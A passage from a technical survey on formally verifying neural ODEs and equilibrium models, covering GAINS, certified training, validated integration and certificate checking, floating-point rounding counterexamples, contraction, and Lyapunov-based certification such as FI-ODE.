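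It is less clear whether disturbed step sizes cause the masking. If they do, a looser tolerance should increase it. With Dormand–Prince, raising the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 made the disturbances about ten times as large, but accuracy after 20 PGD steps rose only from 63.87% to 71.20%. For the two other adaptive solvers, accuracy was highest at the middle tolerance of 0.01. Each result also comes from a separately trained model, so the weights differ as well as the solver.

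A proof of robustness avoids this problem because it does not depend on an attack failing. But it must account for the solver's changing steps, which an attacker can easily influence. Zeqiri and colleagues attacked the step sequence by pushing the error estimates of the first two steps towards the nearest value at which the solver would choose a different step. At ε = 0.1, they changed the sequence for 98.9% of the first 1,000 MNIST test images after standard training, and 99.3% after adversarial training, which uses attacked images.

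A changed sequence counted as a success even if the label stayed the same, so these figures are not misclassification rates. The attack also targeted the researchers' own modified solver, which has only three choices after each step. An ordinary adaptive solver adjusts its step size continuously, so almost any change to the input changes its steps.

### Limiting the solver to a grid of step sizes

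That modified solver is the basis of GAINS, the verifier that Zeqiri and colleagues built. They call it a *controlled adaptive solver*. It uses the same error estimate δ as an ordinary adaptive solver of order p, but it can only keep the step size h or change it by a fixed whole-number factor α:

- if δ ≤ α⁻ᵖ, accept the step and use αh for the next one
- if α⁻ᵖ < δ ≤ 1, accept the step and keep h
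- if δ > 1, reject the step and repeat it with h/α.

The threshold is α⁻ᵖ because lengthening a step by a factor of α multiplies the error estimate by about αᵖ. If δ is at most α⁻ᵖ, the longer step should still pass the test. GAINS uses α = 2 and a solver of order 5, so its threshold is 1/32, or about 0.031.

| Error estimate δ | Ordinary solver multiplies h by | Controlled solver multiplies h by |
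|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.19 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.5 |

Two other details keep the number of possible step sizes finite. The controlled solver's first step size is always an average that it recorded during training, whereas an ordinary solver computes its first step size from the input. The controlled solver also shortens its last step to end exactly at the final time.

The controlled solver takes shorter steps than an ordinary one. It needs at most α times as many steps, as long as the ordinary solver never changes its step size by more than a factor of α at once. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the difference in accuracy between models using the two kinds of solver was within the variation between training runs.

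### Merging the possible paths

The solver can now follow only a finite number of paths from a given input set, but that number still grows exponentially with the integration time. GAINS builds a graph so that it doesn't have to follow each path separately. Each node (t, h) represents the solver at time t with next step size h, and stores a box containing every state the solver could be in at that point. If two paths arrive at the same time with the same next step size, they share a node, and GAINS enlarges the node's box to cover both.

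Zeqiri and colleagues give a small example with a first step of 1/2, a factor of 2 and a final time of 1. GAINS takes one step from the whole input set and bounds δ. The bounds rule out increasing the step size, but the solver may accept or reject the step. If it accepts, it moves to (1/2, 1/2), and if it rejects, it moves to (0, 1/4). From (0, 1/4), the bounds show that the solver accepts the step but may or may not double the next one, so it moves to (1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/2).

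Suppose that all later steps of length 1/2 and 1/4 behave in the same way. The complete graph is then:

| Node (time, next step) | Possible decisions | Next nodes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/2) | accept or reject | (1/2, 1/2) or (0, 1/4) |
| (0, 1/4) | accept, and keep or double h | (1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/2) |
| (1/4, 1/2) | accept or reject | (3/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/4) |
| (1/4, 1/4) | accept, and keep or double h | (1/2, 1/4) or (1/2, 1/2) |
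| (1/2, 1/2) | accept or reject | end or (1/2, 1/4) |
| (1/2, 1/4) | accept, and keep or double h | (3/4, 1/4) |
| (3/4, 1/4) | accept | end |

At time 3/4, only 1/4 remains, so the solver shortens any longer step to 1/4. Following the nine paths through this graph one by one would take 43 solver steps, while GAINS takes seven, one from each node before the end.

GAINS always continues from the node with the earliest time. If several nodes share that time, it picks the one with the longest step. An accepted step leads to a later time, and a rejected one leads to a shorter step at the same time. When GAINS reaches a node, it has therefore already processed every path into it, and the node's box is complete.

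As the integration time T increases, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to T log T, and the number of connections at most in proportion to (T log T)².

### Merging linear bounds

Boxes don't record how the final state depends on the input, so GAINS also computes linear bounds by back-substitution, working backwards from the end of the graph. A layered network has only one path to follow, but in this graph several paths can lead from a node to the end. Each path may give a different upper bound on the same output, and each bound is valid only for inputs that take its path. A bound for the whole node must therefore be at least as large as all of them.

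The maximum of two linear functions is usually not linear, so back-substitution cannot continue with it directly. Zeqiri and colleagues solve this by rewriting it as

max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

Verifiers can already bound a ReLU by a straight line, and GAINS uses this to merge two linear upper bounds into one. Suppose that z lies in [−1, 1] and the two bounds are u₁ = 1 + 0.5z and u₂ = 1 − 0.5z. Their maximum is u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁), which equals u₁ + ReLU(−z). On this interval, ReLU(−z) is at most 0.5 − 0.5z, so adding u₁ gives the single bound 1.5, the smallest constant that covers both lines. GAINS repeats the procedure for more than two bounds and merges lower bounds in the same way.

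A linear program could find a tighter merged bound in up to about 75 dimensions, but in tests it took around 100,000 times as long. Verifying one image can require several hundred of these merges, some in 512 dimensions.

### Training models that GAINS can verify

Even with these techniques, the bounds are too loose for models trained in the usual way. Zeqiri and colleagues therefore use *certified training*, which adjusts the weights to make the computed bounds tighter. The loss has three parts:

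loss = (1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × worst-case loss + 0.01 × width of the output bounds

GAINS computes the worst-case loss from the boxes instead of from an attack. The weight w rises from 0 to 2/3 during training, while the perturbation size grows from 0 to its target.

Building the whole graph for every training image would take too long, so training uses only a few sampled paths per image, two to eight on MNIST. Early in training, the sampled paths stay close to the path of the unperturbed image, and later they spread over the graph. The worst-case loss can therefore miss some paths. This does not affect the final proofs, which use the full graph.

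The MNIST results cover the first 1,000 test images and are averages over three training runs. "Survived" means the model classified the image correctly and a 200-step PGD attack failed, and "proved" is the certified accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | ε = 0.1: survived | ε = 0.1: proved | ε = 0.2: survived | ε = 0.2: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
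| Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Certified, target 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| Certified, target 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |

The 0% for adversarial training reflects loose bounds. Those models may well be robust on many of the images where the attack failed, but we can't tell how many from these results. Certified training nearly closes the gap between accuracy under attack and provable accuracy, though it lowers ordinary accuracy by three to seven percentage points.

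These models are much larger than the nonlinear neural ODEs other deterministic tools have handled. The ODE block has 512 state variables and a convolutional vector field with ReLUs, while the nonlinear models in the NNVODE and TNODEV studies had at most 12 variables. A perturbation of 0.1 is also about 50 times as large as the 0.5/255 perturbation those tools used to verify classifiers with linear blocks. But GAINS trained its models to be verifiable, and its proofs cover the solver's steps rather than the exact flow.

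Certified accuracy is considerably lower on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, the best certified accuracy at 0.1 was 62.5%. On CIFAR-10, Zeqiri and colleagues certified 57.1% of images at a perturbation of 0.001, with an ordinary accuracy of 60.8%. They present this as evidence that GAINS scales to CIFAR-10, but 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in a standard 8-bit image, so the input set around such an image contains no other 8-bit image.

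### Forecasts for intensive-care patients

GAINS can also verify forecasts. PhysioNet is a dataset of 8,000 intensive care patient records, each with up to 48 hours of measurements of 35 quantities, such as temperature, taken at irregular times. The model predicts the last measurement in a record without using data from the 6, 12 or 24 hours before it. A recurrent network computes a starting state from the earlier data, and a neural ODE computes how that state changes up to the time of the prediction.

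A forecast has no label to preserve, so the property limits how much an altered input can increase the error:

worst error < 1.1 × original error + 0.01

For most quantities, Zeqiri and colleagues measure errors and perturbations in standard deviations. The table shows the results for ε = 0.1, with certified training at a target of 0.2:

| Hours withheld | Training | Mean error | Survived attack | Proved |
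|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Standard | 0.474 | 13.7% | 0% |
| 6 | Certified | 0.576 | 96.4% | 93.1% |
| 12 | Standard | 0.499 | 16.6% | 0% |
| 12 | Certified | 0.529 | 87.8% | 80.3% |
| 24 | Standard | 0.512 | 23.6% | 0% |
| 24 | Certified | 0.537 | 92.3% | 89.4% |

The model with the most proofs also has the largest error. Its average error is 0.576, 22% higher than the standard model's 0.474 on the same task. The property allows a larger increase in error when a model is less accurate, so an altered input may add up to 0.068 to this model's error but only 0.057 to the standard model's. The percentages are therefore not based on one fixed standard, though the effect is small compared with the jump from 0% to 93.1%.

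These results date from 2023. The June 2026 survey by Sayed and colleagues lists no successor, but it also omits GAINS, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Errors in the bounding computation

Solver error can also affect tools that aim to cover the exact flow. TNODEV, for example, solves its bounding equations with an ordinary solver, which can return an upper bound that is slightly too low.

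For the two-variable example, the bounding equation was dr/dt = −r + tanh(r), starting from r = 0.1. Its solution falls at a decreasing rate, so an Euler step always lands below it. One step of length 1 gives an upper bound that is about 0.0000016 too low. The error does no harm here because the correct bound is almost twice the true half-width, but it shows that numerical integration can produce an invalid bound even when the formula is sound.

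*Validated integration* removes this error by returning a set, rather than one approximate solution, and proving that the exact solution lies inside it. It must account for everything the approximation leaves out, and round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Taylor-model tools prove containment by testing whether integrating the equation maps a candidate set into itself.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) applies this test to the equation dx/dt = x², using exact fractions, which need no rounding. For starting points z in [1, 5/4] and times up to 1/8, it tries the polynomial z + z²t with an error of ±1/8. The new error lies between −3/64 and 21/256, which is within the allowed ±1/8.

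### Checking the result instead of the tool

The test is simple, but the software that performs it is not. Qian and Platzer found unsound results in two well-known tools with the same equation:

- Flow\* started from [7/8, 9/8] and returned an upper bound about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ too low. It also reported a property as safe that an exact solution violates.
- The validated solver that JuliaReach uses started from 1 and returned an upper bound at t = 1/8 about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ below the true value, 8/7.

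Both errors are tiny compared with the sets in the published neural ODE experiments, but if a containment test is faulty, the next error may not be tiny.

Proving that a large, fast program is free of such faults is hard. Qian and Platzer instead ask the tool to export a certificate that a smaller program can check. Solvers for logical formulas already work this way. For each time step, the certificate contains the Taylor model and the sets over which it should hold. The checker then verifies that:

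1. the first step covers the whole input set
2. each Taylor model passes the containment test, with a small margin
3. the states at the end of each step lie inside the starting set of the next
4. all the enclosures satisfy the safety property.

The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for reasoning about programs with differential equations. Qian and Platzer prove that every sequence of Taylor models that passes these tests has a proof in this logic, so the logic has all the rules needed to verify correct computations of this kind.

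They wrote one checker for the theorem prover KeYmaera X and a faster one in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Of 17 certificates, the Lean checker accepted the eight from a tool called Ariadne and rejected the nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach. A rejection shows that the containment argument fails, but the reachable set may still be correct. In eight of the nine rejected certificates, the argument failed at the first step.

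The Lean checker took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes to check the accepted certificates, the largest of which was 767 megabytes. It runs as compiled code, so users also have to trust Lean's compiler. The KeYmaera X version depends on a much smaller trusted core, but it took between seven and nine minutes to check just ten steps of the easiest problems.

None of these problems is a neural ODE. The format accepts only polynomial vector fields with rational coefficients, which excludes ReLU fields. A tanh field can become polynomial if each tanh unit gets its own variable, as in the four-variable version of the running example. The new variables must start at exact tanh values, which the format cannot express, but a slightly larger starting set containing those values would be enough. The difficulty is size, since the largest of these problems has seven variables and a vector field with two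 hidden layers of 64 tanh units each would gain 128.

A checked certificate also covers only the exact flow. For it to cover the program, someone still has to bound the error of the solver the program uses.

### Floating-point rounding

Rounding can invalidate a proof even for an ordinary layered network. Verifiers usually reason about real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and so does the verifier. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which this difference matters. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search works as follows:

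1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove that it is robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the allowed input set that comes closest to changing the label.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixels until rounding tips the network over to another label.

The result is an image that the network misclassifies, although the verifier reported that no such image exists. The last step works because rounding errors vary irregularly, so changing one pixel by less than a millionth can shift the scores unpredictably.

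The same weights can give different results on different hardware. Jia and Rinard compared five PyTorch implementations of convolution on CPUs and GPUs, and found that the implementations usually had different rounding errors. A counterexample for one implementation may not work on another. A proof would therefore have to specify the implementation or allow for the rounding errors of all of them.

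*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations near unaltered test images, within the distance certified as safe. The darkened images alone make the attack look somewhat artificial, since their brightness was chosen to put them at the edge of what the verifier could prove.

Rounding outwards at every operation would close this gap, and Jia and Rinard note that some verifiers already do this for simple implementations. They also suggest quantised networks, which use whole numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic. Methods designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones, as *Getting a-Round Guarantees* points out, so a verifier has to model the quantised network itself.

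For a neural ODE with fixed steps, rounding error is usually much smaller than the solver's error. Two Runge–Kutta steps in the two-variable example have an error of about 0.0002, while single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. Both errors are much smaller than the 0.009 gap between the largest exact value and the limit of 0.06.

An adaptive solver can turn a rounding error into a much larger one. Suppose GAINS proves that δ is at most 0.99999999 for every input in the set, so the solver always accepts the step. If the running program computes 1.0000001 because of rounding, it rejects the step and follows a path that is not in the graph. The final state can then differ by about as much as the solver's own error. Zeqiri and colleagues do not describe a way to account for this. A verifier could cover such cases by following both paths whenever δ is close to a threshold,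 as long as it has a bound on the rounding error in δ.

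## Can a neural ODE be designed so that the property follows from its equations?

Some properties of a neural ODE follow from a condition on its vector field at each state. A developer who shows that the condition holds throughout a region can prove the property without solving the equation or computing a reachable set. The main conditions establish contraction, forward invariance or the existence of a Lyapunov function. Researchers often train with penalties for violating these conditions, which makes the conditions more likely to hold but usually does not prove that they do.

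### Contraction

A differential equation is *contracting* if the distance between any two solutions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ρt) for some rate ρ > 0. The test uses the symmetric part of the Jacobian J, which is the average of J and its transpose. Its largest eigenvalue is the fastest relative rate at which the vector field can push two neighbouring states apart. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use this eigenvalue to bound a model's sensitivity. If it is at most δ at every state, any two solutions x and y satisfy

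‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(δT) ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

A negative δ means that the equation is contracting.

In the two-variable example, let s₁ = 1 − tanh²(x₁) and s₂ = 1 − tanh²(x₂). Then

J = [−1 s₂; −s₁ −1]

and its symmetric part has eigenvalues −1 ± |s₂ − s₁|/2. Both s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the largest eigenvalue is at most −1/2 everywhere. Within 0.141 of the origin, s₁ and s₂ differ by at most 0.02, and the largest eigenvalue is at most about −0.99.

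The starting square fits inside this disk, and the origin is a stationary solution. Every solution that starts in the square therefore moves towards the origin and stays in the disk, where the faster rate applies. At t = 1, its distance from the origin is at most 0.141 × e^(−0.99), or about 0.053, which proves that x₁ is at most 0.06. The corners actually end about 0.052 from the origin. The global rate of 1/2 gives a bound of 0.086, which is too loose to prove the property.

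For the same disk, Grönwall's inequality gave only 0.58. The contraction bound also stays tight over time. At t = 10 it is about 0.000007, while the interval bound is still about 0.097.

These bounds apply to the exact flow, but a solver's steps may not contract at all if they are long. Near the origin, an Euler step of length 1 rotates the square without shrinking it, and a step of length 2 multiplies distances by about 2.2.

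### Contraction by design and by penalty

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, designed a family of equations that contract for any trained weights:

dx/dt = (Q − γI)(Kᵀ tanh(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI)x)

Training adjusts K, b and L. The fixed matrix Q produces rotation, and γ controls the damping. Zakwan and colleagues prove that the equation is contracting if γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the weights. They recompute γ after each weight update, so the equation is contracting no matter when training stops.

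On MNIST, an eight-layer version of the contracting model classified 89.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for a residual network. Under strong Gaussian noise, the contracting model kept 81.9% accuracy, while the residual network fell to 30.6%. The gain under noise is large compared with the eight-point loss on clean images, but random noise is much weaker than an attack, and the experiment certified no images.

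The experiment also used Euler steps of length 0.1, which the theorem does not cover. With the experiment's κ of 0.0004, no L term, and a matrix K whose largest singular value is 1, the threshold for γ is about 25. One Euler step can then multiply a difference between two states by 1.5. A shorter step would restore contraction.

A simpler condition applies to the equation dx/dt = σ(Wx + b). Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, assume that the slope of σ always lies between m and M, with m > 0. The equation contracts if every row i of W satisfies

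−2m Wᵢᵢ > ρ + M Σ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|), summed over all j ≠ i

The paper gives the contraction rate as ρ, but the condition implies a rate of only ρ/2. A developer can make any matrix W satisfy the condition by lowering its diagonal entries.

The condition can be much stricter than contraction requires. Suppose m = 0.5, M = 1, ρ = 1, and W has off-diagonal entries 1 and −1. The formula requires diagonal entries below −3, although about −1.2 is enough for the same rate. The condition also excludes tanh, whose slope approaches zero, and ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs. The two-variable example can use tanh because it has a separate −x term.

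Zakwan and colleagues also turn contraction into two training penalties, which differ in what they can prove:

- The Jacobian penalty checks the eigenvalue condition only at states that the training images visit. Even a penalty of zero leaves the states between them unchecked.
- The weight penalty measures violations of the inequality above, which does not depend on the state. If it reaches zero, the equation contracts everywhere.

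They report that the penalties raised average accuracy by up to 34% under noise and up to 30% under attack, compared with ordinary neural ODEs.

Strict contraction limits what a model can learn. If the equation does not change with time, all its solutions approach a single equilibrium, even when they start from inputs of different classes. Zakwan and colleagues respond that the classes need not merge before the state reaches the last layer, because the final time is finite and the contraction rate is adjustable.

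De Marinis and colleagues instead let differences grow by a limited factor. During training, they look for the smallest change to the weight matrix that lowers the largest eigenvalue to a target δ for every possible combination of activation slopes. With δ = 0.5 and T = 1, for example, differences grow by a factor of at most 1.65. On four image datasets, models trained with this method withstood attacks better than conventionally trained models.

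That bound is proven only if the calculation finds the worst combination of slopes. The eigenvalue is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum occurs when every slope is at one end of its range. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ such combinations, and a search that misses the worst one underestimates the growth factor.

### Why a stable end state does not prove a robust label

A classifier reads the state at a fixed time T, but stability often concerns what happens eventually. Consider

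dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

Every solution tends to zero, but if x₂ starts 0.1 higher, x₁ is 0.37 higher at t = 1. Zakwan and colleagues object to designs that rely on asymptotic stability for this reason. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian is 4, and because it is positive, a small difference between two solutions can grow before it shrinks.

Measuring distance differently can make the same equation contracting. If y = 20x₂ replaces x₂, the largest eigenvalue becomes −0.75. But the initial change of 0.1 becomes 2 in the new coordinate, so the bound must include this factor of 20. The output can therefore still change a lot even when the equation is proved contracting in a weighted distance.

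Software can search for suitable weightings by solving a *linear matrix inequality*, a convex problem that requires certain matrices to have only positive or only negative eigenvalues. *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis* (2025) uses such inequalities to make neural ODEs with one or several layers contract on a given set, then designs controllers from them. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper inequalities for continuous-time recurrent networks with common activation functions. Both papers aim mainly at reliable dynamics and control. To certify a label, one would still have to account for the layers around the ODE block.

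The last layer can undo contraction completely. If the flow shrinks every distance by a factor of e and the last layer multiplies its weights by e, the predictions are exactly as robust as before. For a linear last layer with weight vectors w, a sufficient condition for class c to stay ahead of class j is

e^(δT) × (change in the starting state) × ‖w_c − w_j‖ < score gap

Contraction therefore helps only if the model preserves the gap between classes better than it preserves the perturbation.

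Models with several stable equilibria have a different weakness, because a small change in the starting point can send the solution to a different equilibrium. For example, dx/dt = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1, and a solution starting at −0.01 goes to −1 while one starting at 0.01 goes to 1. De Marinis and colleagues describe SODEF, a defence that gives the ODE stable equilibria and pushes them apart. A proof of robustness would also need to show that every perturbed input leads to the same equilibrium.

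Resistance to attacks cannot fill this gap, because gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Lyapunov functions and forward invariance

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns a non-negative number to each state and never increases along a solution. The condition on the vector field is

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

where ∇V is the gradient of V. In the two-variable example, V = x₁² + x₂² works. A short calculation gives ∇V · f ≤ −V, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) and the distance from the origin at least as fast as e^(−t/2). This matches the global contraction rate.

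A solution can never leave a region where V is at most some constant c. Such a region is *forward invariant*. Proving forward invariance directly requires checking only the boundary. If a smooth function h defines the safe set as h(x) ≥ 0 and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

This is a form of Nagumo's theorem. The earlier proof that no solution leaves the starting box in the two-variable example uses the same idea.

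### FI-ODE: train first, then check the boundary

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) uses forward invariance to certify image classifiers. The ODE's state p is a list of class probabilities that always starts with all classes equal. The image z is an input to the vector field, dp/dt = f(p, z), so changing the image changes the equation instead of the starting point.

For an image with correct label y, the Lyapunov function is

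V(p) = 1 − (p_y − the largest other probability)

On the decision boundary, where the correct class ties for first place, V equals 1. The label is robust to changes of Euclidean length up to ε if every point on this boundary satisfies

∇V · f(p, z) ≤ −ε L_V L_f

L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f limits how fast the vector field changes with the image. The right-hand side accounts for the worst permitted change to the image. The network's orthogonal layers make L_f equal to 1, and L_V is √2. At ε = 0.141, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary.

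Training penalises violations at sampled states. A separate procedure then proves the condition:

1. Place a grid of points on the decision boundary, with each probability a multiple of 1/40.
2. Check the condition at every grid point.
3. Use a Lipschitz bound or CROWN to cover the states between them.

The vector field also contains a small optimisation problem that keeps the probabilities non-negative and summing to 1. CROWN had no rule for this step, so the researchers derived interval bounds for it.

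The CIFAR-10 results show how far a penalty can be from a proof. All figures are percentages of the 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.141:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| Lyapunov penalty and Lipschitz limit | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| Lyapunov penalty and focused sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
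| All three, as in FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The model that performed best under attack had no certified images. Without a limit on the Lipschitz constant L_f, the margin that the proof requires can become too large for any trained model to meet. Limiting L_f makes certification possible but lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4.5 points. Focused sampling, which concentrates training on the correct class's region, adds less than one point of certified accuracy.

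On MNIST, FI-ODE certified 95.75% of images at ε = 0.1 and 81.65% at ε = 0.2. A method for fixed-point models certified 99 of 100 images at 0.1, but it required too much computation to run on the full test set. Here ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so these perturbations are much smaller than those in the GAINS results. GAINS allows each pixel to change by 0.1, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 2.8 on an MNIST image.

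The grid limits FI-ODE to models with few classes. For ten classes and a spacing of 1/40, the grid has 41 million points. The Lipschitz check took 2.8 seconds and certified 33.46% of CIFAR-10 images, while CROWN took 240 seconds and certified 42.27%. These times are probably per image, since each image has its own vector field. Doubling the spacing to 1/20 cuts the number of points by a factor of about 110, but the Lipschitz check then certifies no images.

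Huang and colleagues also certified a controller for a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without constant correction. The segway's equations have three state variables and come from physics, and only the controller is a neural network. They aimed to keep the segway inside a safe region even if each of 11 physical parameters differed from its usual value by up to 2%.

With adversarial training but no focused sampling, 97.8% of the hardest simulated runs stayed safe, but the researchers could not certify the controller. With both techniques, every run stayed safe and they could certify it. Certification took 55 minutes, compared with 3 seconds when the parameters were fixed.

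All these proofs concern the vector field, so they hold for the exact flow at all later times. A numerical solution computed with long steps could still cross the boundary.

### Enforcing invariance while the model runs

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*, correct the model as it runs instead of checking it after training. They require

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose a vehicle at position x must not pass a wall at x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α(h) = 2h, its speed can be at most 2(1 − x). That allows a speed of 1 at x = 0.5 but only 0.2 at x = 0.9, so the vehicle slows down and never reaches the wall.

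At each solver step, a quadratic program finds the smallest change to selected weights that satisfies this condition, and the model uses the changed weights for that step. For nonlinear layers, the program controls how fast the weights change, which keeps its constraints linear.

In one experiment, a neural ODE had to follow a spiral without entering forbidden areas. The ordinary model entered them, but every corrected version stayed out and had a lower prediction error. Correcting the output layer took about two to eight times as long as running the ordinary model, depending on how many weights could change. The method also enforced 34 limits on the 17-dimensional state of a simulated walking robot. In 100 driving tests with noisy sensors, the corrected controller avoided collisions and stayed closer to the ideal path than the ordinary neural ODE.

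The theorem requires the condition to hold at every moment, but the program enforces it only at solver steps. In the wall example, an Euler step of length 0.6 from x = 0.5 at the permitted speed of 1 ends at x = 1.1, beyond the wall. Steps of up to 0.5 are safe here, but other systems need their own step-length bounds.

The method needs smooth activation functions and a known safe set. It suits a robot with fixed joint limits, but it cannot keep an image classifier in the correct class's region, because the correct class is not known in advance.

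## How are models with fixed points, loops and branches verified?

Contraction also helps to verify models that contain no differential equation. A *deep equilibrium model* applies the same layer f repeatedly until the state stops changing. Its output comes from a solution z of

z = f(z, x)

where x is the input. As with other fixed-point layers, the number of passes depends on x, so no single layer graph describes the model. The same z is a stationary state of the neural ODE dz/dt = −z + f(z, x), which is why the two kinds of model share much of their theory.

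### When the equation has exactly one solution

An equilibrium model may have no solution, or several, in which case the output depends on the solver. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, avoid this with a condition on the weights. Their model solves

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where σ is an activation function such as ReLU. There is exactly one solution for every input if the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of W are all at most 1 − m, for some margin m > 0. Training would normally break this condition, so they build W as

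W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B, which can be any square matrices. The term −AᵀA can only lower the eigenvalues, and B − Bᵀ has no symmetric part. The condition is equivalent to contraction of the linear equation dz/dt = −z + Wz, an instance of the link that *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) describes between contracting systems and monotone operators.

Even a unique solution can be hard to reach by plain repetition. Take z = ReLU(−4z + 1), whose only solution is 0.2. Starting from 0, repetition gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Winston and Kolter instead use solvers that provably converge, the simplest of which moves only a fraction α of the way at each pass:

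z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(−4z + 1))

With α = 0.2, this reaches 0.2 in one pass.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, derive a condition for the largest change in any coordinate, which suits images whose pixels can all change a little. Every row i of W must satisfy

Wᵢᵢ + Σ |Wᵢⱼ| < 1, summed over all j ≠ i

possibly after rescaling the coordinates. Neither condition implies the other. The matrix [0 3; −3 0] meets only the eigenvalue condition, and [0 3; 0 0] meets only the row condition.

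Their theory also bounds how far the solution moves when the input changes. If f changes by at most ℓ times the change in x, and its one-sided Lipschitz constant in z is c < 1, then

change in z ≤ ℓ / (1 − c) × change in x

The one-sided constant measures how fast f can push two states apart, and it can be negative.

More recently, Sato (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, restructured an image classifier so that its iterations provably converge, which made it up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10 with a small loss of accuracy. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) shows that when a model's weights are rounded to fewer bits, the eigenvalue condition still holds if the rounding changes W by a matrix of norm less than m.

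### Enclosing the solutions without unrolling the loop

A one-variable model shows how to bound the solutions for a whole set of inputs:

z = 0.5 tanh(z) + x, with x in [−0.1, 0.1]

The box [−0.2, 0.2] contains every solution. For any z in this box and any permitted x, the right-hand side is at most 0.5 tanh(0.2) + 0.1, or about 0.199, and by symmetry at least −0.199. The right-hand side therefore maps the box into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the box contains a solution for every permitted x. Each x has only one solution, because the right-hand side at least halves the distance between any two states, and two solutions for the same x would have to stay the same distance apart. The proof does not depend on how many passes the solver makes.

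The bound from Jafarpour and colleagues gives the same box, since 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A tool can tighten this box by repeatedly applying the equation to it. Each solution maps to itself, so it stays inside the image of any box that contains it. Three applications reduce the half-width from 0.2 to 0.1987, 0.1981 and then 0.1978, which proves that z never exceeds 0.198, close to the true maximum of about 0.1975.

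The method needs a suitable first guess. The box [−0.19, 0.19] fails because its image reaches 0.194, which is outside the box. Starting from the solution for x = 0 and repeatedly applying the equation also fails, because the half-widths (0.1, 0.150, 0.174, ...) grow towards 0.1975 and no box contains the next one. Enlarging the third box by a fifth, to a half-width of 0.209, works because its image has a half-width of only 0.203.

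*Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) computes the box directly. It solves for the lower and upper bounds together as one equilibrium model of twice the size, much as mixed monotonicity does for a differential equation. The row condition guarantees that this larger model also has exactly one solution. In the example, this method gives the exact maximum, 0.1975.

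This equation is also one step of an implicit ODE solver. *Implicit Euler* evaluates the vector field at the end of the step, so taking a step of length 0.5 from state x for dz/dt = tanh(z) means solving z = 0.5 tanh(z) + x. Implicit solvers suit stiff equations, in which some components change much faster than others. The enclosure covers the solver's step rather than the exact flow, which maps 0.1 to about 0.164.

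### When there are several solutions

Replacing 0.5 with 2 gives z = 2 tanh(z) + x, which has three solutions at x = 0: about −1.915, 0 and 1.915. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the box [1.7, 2.1] maps into [1.77, 2.05], so it contains a solution for every input, but it excludes the other two. A proof based on this box therefore does not cover a program whose solver ends up near −1.915.

Solutions can also disappear as x changes. When x falls to about −0.533, the upper two solutions merge at z = 0.881, a point called a *fold*, and for smaller x only one solution remains, near −2.5. The slope of 2 tanh(z) at the fold is exactly 1, and *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (September 2026) notes that no strict-contraction certificate can hold at a fold. The paper therefore uses continuation, which follows one chosen solution as a parameter changes gradually, and applies a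 classical technique to pass simple folds. It claims to be new in posing the problem of certified inference on a selected solution and in analysing its complexity. Following one solution reliably is a different task from enclosing the outputs for a whole set of images.

### Craft: equilibrium models with hundreds of variables

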